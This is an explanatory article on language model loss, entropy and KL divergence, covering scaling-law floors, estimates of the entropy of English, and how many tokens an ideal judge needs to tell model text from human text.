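# What a difference in language model loss means: KL divergence and telling texts apart

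## What loss, entropy and KL divergence measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives high probabilities to the pieces people actually wrote. They track progress with the loss, a number that falls as those probabilities rise. The losses of two large models often differ by a few hundredths of a unit, and it is hard to tell from the losses alone whether that difference is large.

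Information theory divides a language model's loss into two parts. One comes from the unpredictability of human writing itself. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human text. KL divergence also determines how much text a reader needs to tell one source from another. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases a method of forecasting advanced AI on this connection.

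### Loss and perplexity

The pieces are tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the prediction task with an unfinished sentence, "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". "Blue", "green" and "clear" are plausible continuations, and "refrigerator" is not. A language model assigns a probability to each.

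Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 as the next token, and the human author wrote "blue". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.6, which is 0.511. If the author instead wrote a token to which the model gave a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 2.303. The loss is zero when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token the author wrote, and very large when that probability is close to zero. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write the loss this way in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* and use its technical name, cross-entropy loss.

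Logarithms are useful here because a model's probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the loss is the sum divided by the number of tokens. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, preferred a logarithmic measure partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Logarithms in base 2 give the loss in bits, and those in base e give it in nats, which Shannon called "natural units". One nat is 1.443 bits.

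Researchers usually report loss in nats per token. Models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers usually compare them in bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

Perplexity expresses the loss as an equivalent number of equally likely options. It is e raised to the loss in nats, or 2 raised to the loss in bits. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a model with a cross-entropy of 6 bits. Its perplexity is 2⁶ = 64, so it is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 64 equally likely outcomes.

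### Entropy and KL divergence on three words

Suppose the Walden Pond sentence has only three possible endings, and the true human probabilities are 0.5 for "blue", 0.25 for "clear" and 0.25 for "green". Model A gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same order. All of these numbers are made up.

| Next word | Human probability p | −ln p | Model A's probability q | −ln q | ln(p/q) |
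|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.511 | −0.182 |
| clear | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.30 | 1.204 | −0.182 |
| green | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.916 |
| Average, weighted by p | | 1.040 | | 1.132 | 0.092 |

The bottom row shows the three quantities. The average of −ln p, 1.040 nats, is the entropy of the human distribution. A predictor that matched the human probabilities exactly would still have this loss, because people end the sentence in different ways. The average of −ln q, 1.132 nats, is model A's loss. The average of ln(p/q), 0.092 nats, is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. Model A gives "blue" and "clear" too much probability, which lowers its loss slightly on those words, but it gives "green" too little, which raises its loss by more.

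The loss is the sum of the other two, 1.040 + 0.092 = 1.132, and this holds for any pair of distributions. Since ln q = ln p − ln(p/q), substituting into the definition of the loss gives

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q),

or, in words, loss = entropy + KL divergence. The divergence can never be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is Σ q − Σ p, or zero. Turning the ratio over changes the sign, so Σ p ln(p/q) is at least zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. No model can therefore have an expected loss below the entropy.

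In data compression, entropy is the average length of the best possible code for a source, and KL divergence is the extra length that results from using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The best code gives shorter codewords to more common words, about −log₂ p bits for a word of probability p. Here the codewords are 0 for "blue", 10 for "clear" and 11 for "green", which average 1.5 bits, or 1.040 nats. A code based on model A's probabilities needs about 1.633 bits per word on the same human text, which is 0.133 bits, or 0.092 nats, more. (Fractional lengths are possible because a coder can encode long runs of words together.) Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, also interpret the KL term as an excess information rate. A loss that is higher by 0.03 nats per token therefore adds about 30 nats, or 43 bits,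 to the code for a text of 1,000 tokens.

### From three words to human text

Each context has its own set of human probabilities for the next token, and the identity holds in each. It also holds for text as a whole when we average over contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs in human writing. A model's loss per token therefore equals the entropy of human text plus the model's KL divergence from human text, both per token.

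The human probabilities are an idealization that goes back to Shannon, who treated written English as a source that emits symbols one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. He showed that the output of such a source looks more like English as the source takes more context into account. Letters drawn independently at their English frequencies gave gibberish, while words drawn according to how often they follow the previous word in English gave runs like "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

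More context also makes the next token easier to predict, so the entropy depends on how much context the predictor sees. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the loss as an average over positions in the context window, the text the model can see. At the position with n earlier tokens, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the next token given those n tokens, which depends only on the data and falls as n grows. A perfect predictor that sees only the last hundred tokens therefore has a higher loss than one that sees the last thousand, and a value for the entropy of human text holds only for a particular context length and body of text.

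Part of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove, because different authors might have continued the same passage in different ways and a model can't give probability 1 to each of their choices at once. One common description of the loss can obscure this. In training, the target at each position is the single token that the author wrote, so Yan and colleagues describe the true distribution as having probability 1 on that token and 0 everywhere else. That distribution has no entropy, which makes the whole loss at that position seem to be divergence that a better model could remove.

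### Why the entropy drops out of a loss gap

The entropy of human text is hard to estimate, but comparing two models does not require it. Take a second invented model, model B, which gives "blue", "clear" and "green" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its loss is 1.050 nats and its divergence from the human distribution is 0.010. The loss gap between A and B is 1.132 − 1.050 = 0.082, and the difference between their divergences is 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082. In general,

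loss of A − loss of B = KL(human‖A) − KL(human‖B),

because both losses contain the same entropy and subtraction removes it. The perplexities are 3.10 and 2.86. Their ratio is 1.086, and the logarithm of that ratio is again 0.082. Varshney and colleagues derive the same relation and offer the perplexity ratio as a language-independent notion of a performance gap.

Entropy cancels only when both models are scored on the same text. Lascarides says there is no way to tell whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good, since a low figure may mean a good model or an easy text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, on the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.026 on Ubuntu chat logs. This threefold difference reflects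 both the predictability of the text and the quality of the model. Gopher scored 0.377 and 1.090. Subtracting Chinchilla's scores from Gopher's leaves gaps of 0.040 and 0.064 in Chinchilla's favour, and the entropy of the code or chat does not affect either gap.

A loss gap is the difference between two models' divergences from the human distribution, not the divergence between the models themselves. Suppose a third invented model, C, gives 0.6 to "blue", 0.1 to "clear" and 0.3 to "green", which is model A with the last two probabilities swapped. Since people write "clear" and "green" equally often, A and C have identical losses. Yet the KL divergence from A to C is 0.220 nats, more than twice the KL divergence from the human distribution to either model. The distinction also appears in real models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence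 in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated a divergence of around 0.1 bits per byte between training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed.

### The direction that loss leaves out

KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. The divergence from human text to model A is an average over what people write, and equals 0.092 nats. The divergence from model A to human text is an average over what the model writes, and equals 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072 nats.

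The two numbers are close here, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model copies the human probabilities almost perfectly but puts 1% of its probability on "refrigerator", a word that people never write at this point. Its probabilities for the other words shrink by 1%, which raises its loss by only 0.010 nats. The divergence from model to human text is infinite, however, because the model sometimes produces a word that people never would. If the model instead gives no probability to "green", which people do sometimes write, its loss is infinite, while the divergence from model to human text stays small (0.288 nats if the model splits the remaining probability two to one between "blue" and "clear").

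Loss reflects KL divergence in only one direction, from human text to the model. Measuring loss requires human text and the model's probabilities, and both are available. The other direction requires text generated by the model and the probability of that text under human authorship, which cannot be looked up. That direction matters when a judge has to recognize the model's own output. Barnett and Besiroglu use the human-to-model direction when they break down the loss. They describe KL divergence as the "expected surprise" of samples under the model, but that phrase fits the loss better, because their formula for KL divergence gives the surprise in excess of the entropy.

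### The scaling law and its two parts

Loss is exactly the sum of entropy and KL divergence, but a loss value alone doesn't determine how much of it is each. Researchers try to estimate the split from how loss falls as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on images, video and mathematics problems. They found that the losses were fitted well by a constant plus a power-law term that shrinks as model size or compute increases. They called the constant the irreducible loss and took it as an estimate of the data's entropy. They called the shrinking term the reducible loss and took it as an estimate of the KL divergence.

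Treating the constant as the data's entropy and the reducible loss as the KL divergence assumes that, with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computing power, a transformer would match the data's distribution exactly. "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" states this assumption. If it were false, the constant would be higher than the entropy and the reducible loss would understate the divergence. The paper's best case was images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, where the fitted irreducible loss was 602 nats per image and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. For language, the reported fit, which used data from GPT-3 and related models, had no constant term, and the paper says that a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language could not yet be obtained.

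Hoffmann and colleagues did fit a constant for language two years later, from over 400 models. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the fitted floor, the loss the curve approaches as both grow without limit. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size. The third is the penalty for training it for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Their fit gave A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with E = 1.69 nats per token.

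Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fit gives it a size term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.16, so by this estimate the model is roughly 0.25 nats per token from human text. Gopher has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its terms are about 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of 0.30. The predicted loss gap between the two models is around 0.06 nats per token, and E cancels out of it just as the entropy does.

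Papers now routinely equate E with the entropy of human text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does so without qualification. This is a weaker claim than the identity, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates as exact for any model. E is estimated by extending a fitted curve far beyond the models used to fit it, so the estimate will be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape.

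Some evidence casts doubt on the power-law shape. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on larger training runs than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the difference in computing power widened. Yan and colleagues argue that cross-entropy does not truly follow a power law, and that only one component of it does, the part that reflects how highly a model ranks the correct token. Their results support this only weakly. Across their 32 models, a power law explained 90% of the variation in that component on a set of web text, compared with 87% for the ordinary loss. On Wikipedia, the figures were 86% and 84%.

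## Measuring the two losses and estimating the entropy of human text

The measured losses of two equally good models can differ by a few hundredths of a nat per token just because someone tested them differently. A fair comparison uses the same text for both models, and enough of it for chance differences between passages to average out.

### Fair test conditions

Both models should see the same amount of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four models predict English as they see more of the preceding text. On web pages the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters. If a tester cuts documents into short pieces, more of the predictions come near the beginning of a piece, where the model has little preceding text, and the average loss rises. If one developer reports the loss on short pieces and another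 reports it on whole documents, part of the difference between their figures will come from how the documents were cut.

Neither model should have trained on the test text. A model that has memorized a passage gives almost every token a probability near 1, so its loss on that passage can be far below the entropy of human text, which is a lower limit only for the expected loss on new text. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles partly because they are dated, so a tester can choose ones published after a model's training data ended.

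The models' numerical precision matters too. People often run large models in quantized form, with parameters rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Kishino and colleagues compared 50 popular models with copies rounded to 8 bits and found a median KL divergence of 0.44 bits per byte between original and copy. The loss may change by less than that, since two models can have equal losses despite a large KL divergence between them, but it would be unwise to compare one model's quantized copy with another model's original.

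### Converting nats per token to bits per character

Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token is higher even when the total loss for a passage is the same. Comparing losses from different tokenizers therefore requires converting them to bits per byte or per character.

The fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token from Hoffmann and colleagues makes a useful example. One bit is 0.693 nats, so 1.69 nats is 2.44 bits. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, ran the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and counted an average of 4.5 characters per token. That gives

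1.69 / (0.693 × 4.5) = 0.54 bits per character.

For English, bits per character and bits per byte are almost the same, because nearly every character takes one byte. Liu counted 997.5 million characters in a billion bytes of the English Wikipedia. Chinese and Russian characters take two or more bytes each, so the two units differ a lot for those languages.

The conversion is only as accurate as the figure used for characters per token. Scheibner and colleagues counted characters per token for four tokenizers on nine collections of text, and the averages ranged from 3.59 on poetry to 4.79 on web pages. A loss of 1.69 nats per token equals 0.68 bits per character at the lowest average and 0.51 at the highest.

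Small differences between tokenizers can distort the loss gap between two models. On the same web pages, tokens averaged 4.79 characters for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 4.65 characters for a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained. If both models had a hypothetical loss of 2.40 nats per token, they would look equal, but their losses would be 0.723 and 0.745 bits per character. OLMo 2 would be ahead by the equivalent of 0.07 nats per token, more than the gap of about 0.06 that the Hoffmann formula predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher.

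### Averages over different kinds of text

An accurate average can still hide large differences. Suppose a test collection is 30% computer code, 20% scientific papers and 50% chat, counted in tokens. Compared with model B, model A has a loss that is 0.10 nats lower on code, 0.05 lower on papers and 0.08 higher on chat. The overall gap is

0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.

A predicts code better and B predicts chat better, but their overall losses look identical. If the shares of code and chat in the mixture were swapped, A would lead by 0.036 nats with no change to either model. An overall gap therefore depends on the chosen mixture as well as the models, and a gap near zero is weak evidence that the models are alike. Reporting separate figures for each kind of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for the parts of the Pile, avoids this problem.

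### Why post-trained models need different treatment

Loss is most informative about base models, which learn only to predict text. If we sample from a base model at the probabilities it assigns, its output comes from the distribution that the loss evaluates. Post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards breaks this connection by moving the model's probabilities towards the answers developers want and away from what a typical person would have written next.

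A human reply to a question on an internet forum might be a joke, a complaint or a single word, and a base model spreads its probability over all of these. A post-trained assistant may put nearly all of its probability on a polite and complete answer, which would give it a high loss on the human replies. That loss is a poor measure of the quality of the assistant's own answers, which may be better than the human ones. The test also feeds the assistant plain documents, whereas in normal use it usually responds to a user's request.

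Further training can change a model a lot. Across 66 pairs of models and their further-trained versions, Kishino and colleagues found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. At 4.5 characters per token, that is about 1.25 nats per token, or five times the 0.25 nats that the Hoffmann formula implies between Chinchilla and human text. The mean was 1.5 bits per byte, so some pairs had moved much further apart.

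Scheibner and colleagues found a subtler mismatch when they compared each model's loss with its uncertainty, meaning the entropy of the probabilities it assigned. The two should agree on average if the probabilities are accurate, and for three of the models they agreed closely when the context was long. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was systematically more certain than its loss justified, although its loss was in line with the others. Qwen3 is post-trained, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Scheibner and colleagues describe their Llama model as post-trained too, and it showed no such mismatch. Whatever the cause, a model's loss on human text does not determine how varied its own text will be.

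### When the entropy is needed

If two losses are comparable, we can find the gap between them without knowing the entropy of human text, because the entropy cancels when we subtract. We do need the entropy to say how far either model is from human text, to say that one model is, for instance, 20% closer than another, or to work out how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's output from human writing. The distance from human text is the loss minus the entropy, so an error of 0.1 nats in the entropy causes an error of the same size in the distance. That is about 5% of a loss near 2 nats, but about 40% of a distance near 0.25 nats.

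Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English for more than seventy years, with human subjects, compression programs and language models.

### Guessing games and betting games

Shannon ran the first experiment, which he published in 1951. He showed people part of a text and asked them to guess the next character until they got it right. The text used 27 symbols, the lowercase letters and a space. As Liu recounts, Shannon then used the number of guesses to calculate limits on the entropy. If p₁ is the share of characters that took one guess, p₂ the share that took two, and so on, the upper limit is the entropy of those shares:

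H ≤ −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

This works because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the whole text from the list of guess counts. The text therefore can't contain more information than the list.

Shannon's lower limit is Σ k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁) log₂ k. If a subject needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10% and three for 10%, the upper limit is 0.92 bits per character and the lower limit is 0.48. Shannon's own data gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

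Liu points out that the lower limit holds only if the subject is an ideal predictor. His counterexample is a text that strictly alternates between two symbols and so has zero entropy. A subject who deliberately guesses wrong first would always need two guesses, and the formula would give a "lower limit" of 2 bits. Real subjects try to guess well, but they aren't ideal predictors, so 0.6 isn't guaranteed to be a lower limit. Shannon also took all of his passages from a single book. Burton and Licklider repeated the experiment in 1955 with more books and longer contexts, and got 0.7 to 1.3.

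Guesses show only the order in which a subject ranks the possible next characters. Cover and King got more information in 1978 by having people bet. At each step, subjects divided all their money among the 27 symbols and got back 27 times what they had bet on the correct one. Someone who bets a share q of the money on the correct symbol multiplies the total by 27q. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is 4.75 + log₂ q, which is 4.75 bits minus the loss on that character. The growth of the money therefore measures a person's loss in the same sense as a language model's. Cover and King found an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character on the entropy. At a loss of 1.3 bits, the money would grow about elevenfold with every character.

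Neither experiment's result is directly comparable with a modern language model's loss. Language models have to predict capital letters, punctuation and digits as well, which adds to the uncertainty per character. They also use far more context than the subjects could keep in mind.

### Compression records

Lossless compression also sets an upper limit on a text's entropy. The Hutter Prize rewards the best compression of one billion bytes of English Wikipedia, counting the size of the program as well as the compressed file. Zip shrinks the file about threefold. In January 2024, Liu reported that the prize record was a factor of 8.88, or 0.90 bits per character. In a related contest with no limits on running time, a program that uses a small transformer had reached 9.35, or 0.86 bits per character.

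These figures are probably well above the entropy of ordinary prose for a knowledgeable reader. Scheibner and colleagues note that such a program starts with no knowledge of the language and has to learn it while going through the file, whereas a trained language model has already learned it. The Wikipedia file also contains formatting code and timestamps, so its entropy isn't quite that of English.

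Some researchers have tried to extrapolate to a perfect compressor. Liu extended the trend in prize-winning entries to a compression factor of about 10, or 0.80 bits per character. In 2002, Grassberger extrapolated a different program's results to an unlimited codebook and estimated 0.7 ± 0.2 bits per character.

### The lowest loss so far

Trained language models give lower figures. Kishino and colleagues scored many models on 10,000 passages from the Pile and took the lowest average loss, about 0.71 bits per byte, as their estimate of the text's entropy. They call this an upper bound that roughly approximates the entropy if at least one model is close to the text's true distribution.

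Their test could have made the figure too high or too low. The passages averaged only 972 bytes, so the models had little context and the loss was higher than it would be on whole documents. But the Pile is public, and Kishino and colleagues acknowledge that the passages closely resemble the training data of some of their models. If the best model was trained on some of the passages, its loss could be too low to count as an upper bound.

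*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports lower losses for two large base models from Chinese companies, measured on different text and with 512 bytes of context. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682.

Fiction is harder to predict. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories. They plotted the total loss on each story against its length and took the slope of the line, so that the extra difficulty of the first few tokens wouldn't inflate the result. The slope was 2.56 nats per token, or about 0.9 bits per character if tokens average four characters. This is close to what Scheibner and colleagues found for narrative text with a related Llama model. Zhong and colleagues also found lower rates for children's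 stories and higher ones for poetry. Human text has no single entropy, so an estimate from web pages can't be used for novels or scientific papers.

### Why measured losses give only an upper bound

Every entropy estimate from an actual predictor, human or machine, is too high by the predictor's KL divergence from human text, which is unknown. A lower loss lowers the upper bound on the entropy, but it doesn't rule out a better predictor.

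Bounding the entropy from below is much harder. Liu illustrates this with a string of digits from pi, beginning about a hundred places in. The digits look random, and a predictor that treats them as random needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each one. But a short program can produce them all with no uncertainty, and no general procedure can rule out a hidden pattern like this. The example concerns the shortest description of a single string, which Liu warns is different from the entropy of a probabilistic source. The practical difficulty is similar, because a model may be missing a regularity in human writing that nobody has noticed, and this would not be detectable from its loss.

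An upper bound on the entropy is still useful because it gives a lower bound on a model's distance from human text. If the best known model has a loss of 0.638 bits per byte on some new text and another model has 0.682, the second model is at least 0.044 bits per byte from human text, whatever the entropy is. Calculating this minimum requires no extrapolation.

### Text gets more predictable as context grows

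Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fitted equally well with entropy that keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. The entropy would then approach zero, and each further page of a very long text would add less new information than the one before.

Scheibner and colleagues tested this over much longer contexts. They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and their own 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their nine collections of text covered web pages from the public dataset C4, two versions of Wikipedia, BBC news, two sets of poems, and stories with their summaries and analyses. At each position in a text, they measured the code length, which is the loss in bits per character.

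On web pages, the code length was still falling at around 10,000 characters, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The decline was much slower than Hilberg's pattern would suggest. Wikipedia articles also became slowly more predictable, while poems seemed to level off at a higher code length. Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict almost with certainty, and about as much came from generally lower uncertainty about the rest.

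The upper bound could fall without the entropy falling, because the models might make better use of long contexts than short ones. Scheibner and colleagues therefore looked for long-range patterns without using a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance from each other. On web pages, they found small but measurable correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, which supports the idea that distant text helps prediction. Words may depend directly on much earlier words, or the earlier text may gradually reveal something common to the whole document, such as its topic. Scheibner and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and they also say that the differences between genres might come partly from the models' training data.

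The entropy may still level off beyond the range that Scheibner and colleagues measured. Within that range, the right figure depends on how much text the reader sees. For recognizing a standalone 500-token passage, the relevant entropy is the average over its 500 positions. The entropy of a novel's last page, given the pages before it, would be too low.

### The fitted floor and its re-fit

Fitting a scaling law to measured losses can give an estimate of the entropy below the best measured loss. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 0.54 bits per character, which is lower than any of the estimates above.

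Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their raw data, but one of their charts showed each training run as a coloured dot, with the colour indicating the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the dots from the chart file and converted the colours back into losses, to an accuracy of about 0.01. They fitted the same formula to 240 runs and got

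L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The floor had risen by 0.12 nats per token, to about 0.58 bits per character, with a standard error of 0.03. The original authors confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up and so stopped before it found the best constants. Rounding the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication added to the error.

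The new constants are also more believable because they agree with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best balance between model size and data. Both methods gave about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants in their formula implied about 70, while the new ones imply about 20.

The correction lowers Chinchilla's estimated distance from human text from about 0.25 nats per token with the published constants to 0.16 with the re-fit. It also lowers the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher from about 0.06 to 0.026. The floor cancels out of that gap, but the other four constants do not, so a gap calculated from a scaling law is much less reliable than one measured by running both models on the same text.

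The standard error of 0.03 understates the uncertainty because it measures only how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of runs, assuming the formula is correct. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published collections of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those the usual procedure returns. Far beyond the largest runs, the resulting curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better optimization reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

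This ambiguity includes the floor, because a curve with a high floor and a steep descent can pass through nearly the same points as one with a low floor and a gentle descent. In a simple example with one input, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the acceptable combinations of floor, coefficient and exponent formed a long curved band. The Chinchilla re-fit likewise has a higher floor and a steeper data term than the original fit.

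Changing the formula can change the floor even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Hoffmann formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer formula, Farseer, gave one close to zero. The paper suggests that the low value may be more accurate for models with large context windows, because a long enough stretch of code appears only once in any finite collection and so has only one continuation there.

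That argument applies to the collection, though, not to the people who write the code. Even if a passage appears only once in the collection, a programmer could have continued it in several ways, and a model predicting new code still has to divide its probability among them. A floor near zero would therefore make sense for memorized text but is doubtful for new text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists further alternatives to the Hoffmann formula but also notes substantial evidence for it. The alternatives are thus a reason to treat the floor as dependent on the choice of formula, but not a reason to drop Hoffmann's.

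### What the fitted floor refers to

Even a perfectly fitted floor might not equal the entropy of human text. When Barnett first presented the direct approach online, a reader objected that the floor is specific to one architecture, training method and collection of text, so another architecture or training method could have a different floor. The reader also doubted that a floor estimated from general internet text would apply to scientific papers, which were Barnett's main example.

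Barnett largely agreed. He replied that the constant should match the entropy if the models can represent a large enough range of functions, because one can define entropy as the limit of better and better approximations. But he accepted that nobody can be sure these models would reach that limit, and said there was reason to think they would not, since they use only a limited amount of context. He also agreed that scaling data for scientific text would be better, and said he had used the Hoffmann results because nothing more suitable was available.

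The reply holds for an ideal family of models, but it does not show that 1.69 or 1.82 is the entropy of anything in particular. A limited context or an unsuitable architecture would make the floor too high, while errors in the fit can make it too high or too low.

Part of the "irreducible" loss could plausibly become reducible for a system that can observe the world as well as read about it. For example, someone who watched a match can predict a reporter's next sentence about it more easily than someone who didn't. Entropy depends on what the predictor knows, and the figures here are for a predictor that knows only the preceding text and what it learned in training.

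### One loss with several floors

The table below subtracts several possible floors from the measured losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (0.682 bits per byte) and Kimi-K2-Base (0.638 bits per byte). The second row uses the floor that *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extrapolated from the losses of public models under the same test conditions. The last two rows use the Chinchilla floors, converted at 4.5 characters per token. Those floors come from different text with a different context length, so they indicate only how much the choice of floor matters.

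| Assumed floor | Floor (bits per byte) | DeepSeek's distance (bits per byte) | DeepSeek's distance (nats per token) | Kimi's distance (bits per byte) | DeepSeek's distance divided by Kimi's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's own loss | 0.638 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0 | undefined |
| Extrapolation under the same conditions | 0.593 | 0.089 | 0.28 | 0.044 | 2.0 |
| Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.583 | 0.099 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 1.8 |
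| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.542 | 0.140 | 0.44 | 0.096 | 1.5 |

The loss gap between the two models is 0.044 bits per byte in every row, but DeepSeek's distance from human text more than triples from the top row to the bottom. DeepSeek is twice as far from human text as Kimi in the top row and 1.5 times as far in the bottom row. This uncertainty carries over to anything calculated from the distance, including a forecast.

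The table omits the figure of 0.71 bits per byte from Kishino and colleagues because it would make both distances negative, which is impossible. The studies don't contradict each other. They used different texts and different amounts of context, so a floor from one test can't simply be subtracted from a loss in another.

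## How many tokens an ideal judge needs

The closer a model's writing is to human text, the more of it a judge has to read to tell the two apart. The simplest way to calculate how much is to assume an ideal judge, who knows the exact probability of every next token under both human authorship and the model, and weighs the evidence by Bayes' rule. Real judges don't know these probabilities, so they need more text.

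### Adding up the evidence

Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin to choose between a human author and a model, then shows the judge the text one token at a time. If people would write the next token with probability 0.25 and the model with probability 0.10, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, and the odds that a human is writing rise by a factor of 2.5. The coin makes the starting odds even, so the odds after n tokens are the product of n such ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

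S = ln(p₁/q₁) + ln(p₂/q₂) + … + ln(pₙ/qₙ),

where p is the human probability of each token given the text before it, and q is the model's. A positive total favours the human and a negative total favours the model. Liu points out that the judge needs only the ratios. Someone can know that a friend says "cat" twice as often as they do without knowing how often either of them says it.

Suppose a text consists only of endings to the Walden Pond sentence, each chosen independently. With model A as the alternative, every "green" adds 0.916 to the total, and every "blue" or "clear" subtracts 0.182. If the words come from people, the total rises by an average of 0.092 per word, which is the KL divergence from the human distribution to model A. If they come from model A, the total falls by an average of 0.072 per word, which is the divergence in the other direction.

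### Wald's sequential test

The judge also needs a rule for when to stop reading. The standard rule is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The judge picks a confidence level γ and stops as soon as the odds reach γ/(1 − γ) in favor of either source. For 99% confidence the odds must reach 99 to 1, so S must reach 4.595 or −4.595. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever source is writing.

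We can derive the average number of tokens in three steps. T is the threshold ln(γ/(1 − γ)), and we assume that the total lands exactly on T or −T when the judge stops.

We first need to know how often the judge is wrong. Every text that ends at T is γ/(1 − γ) times as probable under human authorship as under the model, so human texts end there γ/(1 − γ) times as often as the model's texts do. The same is true at −T with the roles reversed. Both conditions hold only if each source's texts end at the correct threshold with probability γ and at the wrong one with probability 1 − γ.

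The second step is to find the average final total, which on human text is γT − (1 − γ)T, or (2γ − 1)T.

The third step uses Wald's identity. If a judge adds up independent terms and decides when to stop using only the terms seen so far, the average total equals the average number of terms multiplied by the average term. The average term is the KL divergence per token, D. (In the scaling law, the same letter stood for training tokens.) Dividing by it gives

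average tokens ≈ (2γ − 1) ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / D.

D is the divergence from human to model when the text is human, and from model to human when the text is the model's. In the Walden Pond example, the judge needs about 19 words of human text to reach 90% confidence, or about 24 words of model A's text.

Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science use the name "Wald's approximation" for the assumption that the total lands exactly on a threshold. In practice, the last token usually carries the total a little past the threshold, by an amount statisticians call the overshoot. Barnett and Besiroglu use the same approach, but their main text reverses the sign of the log likelihood ratio partway through, and their appendix gives the threshold as log γ where it should be log(γ/(1 − γ)).

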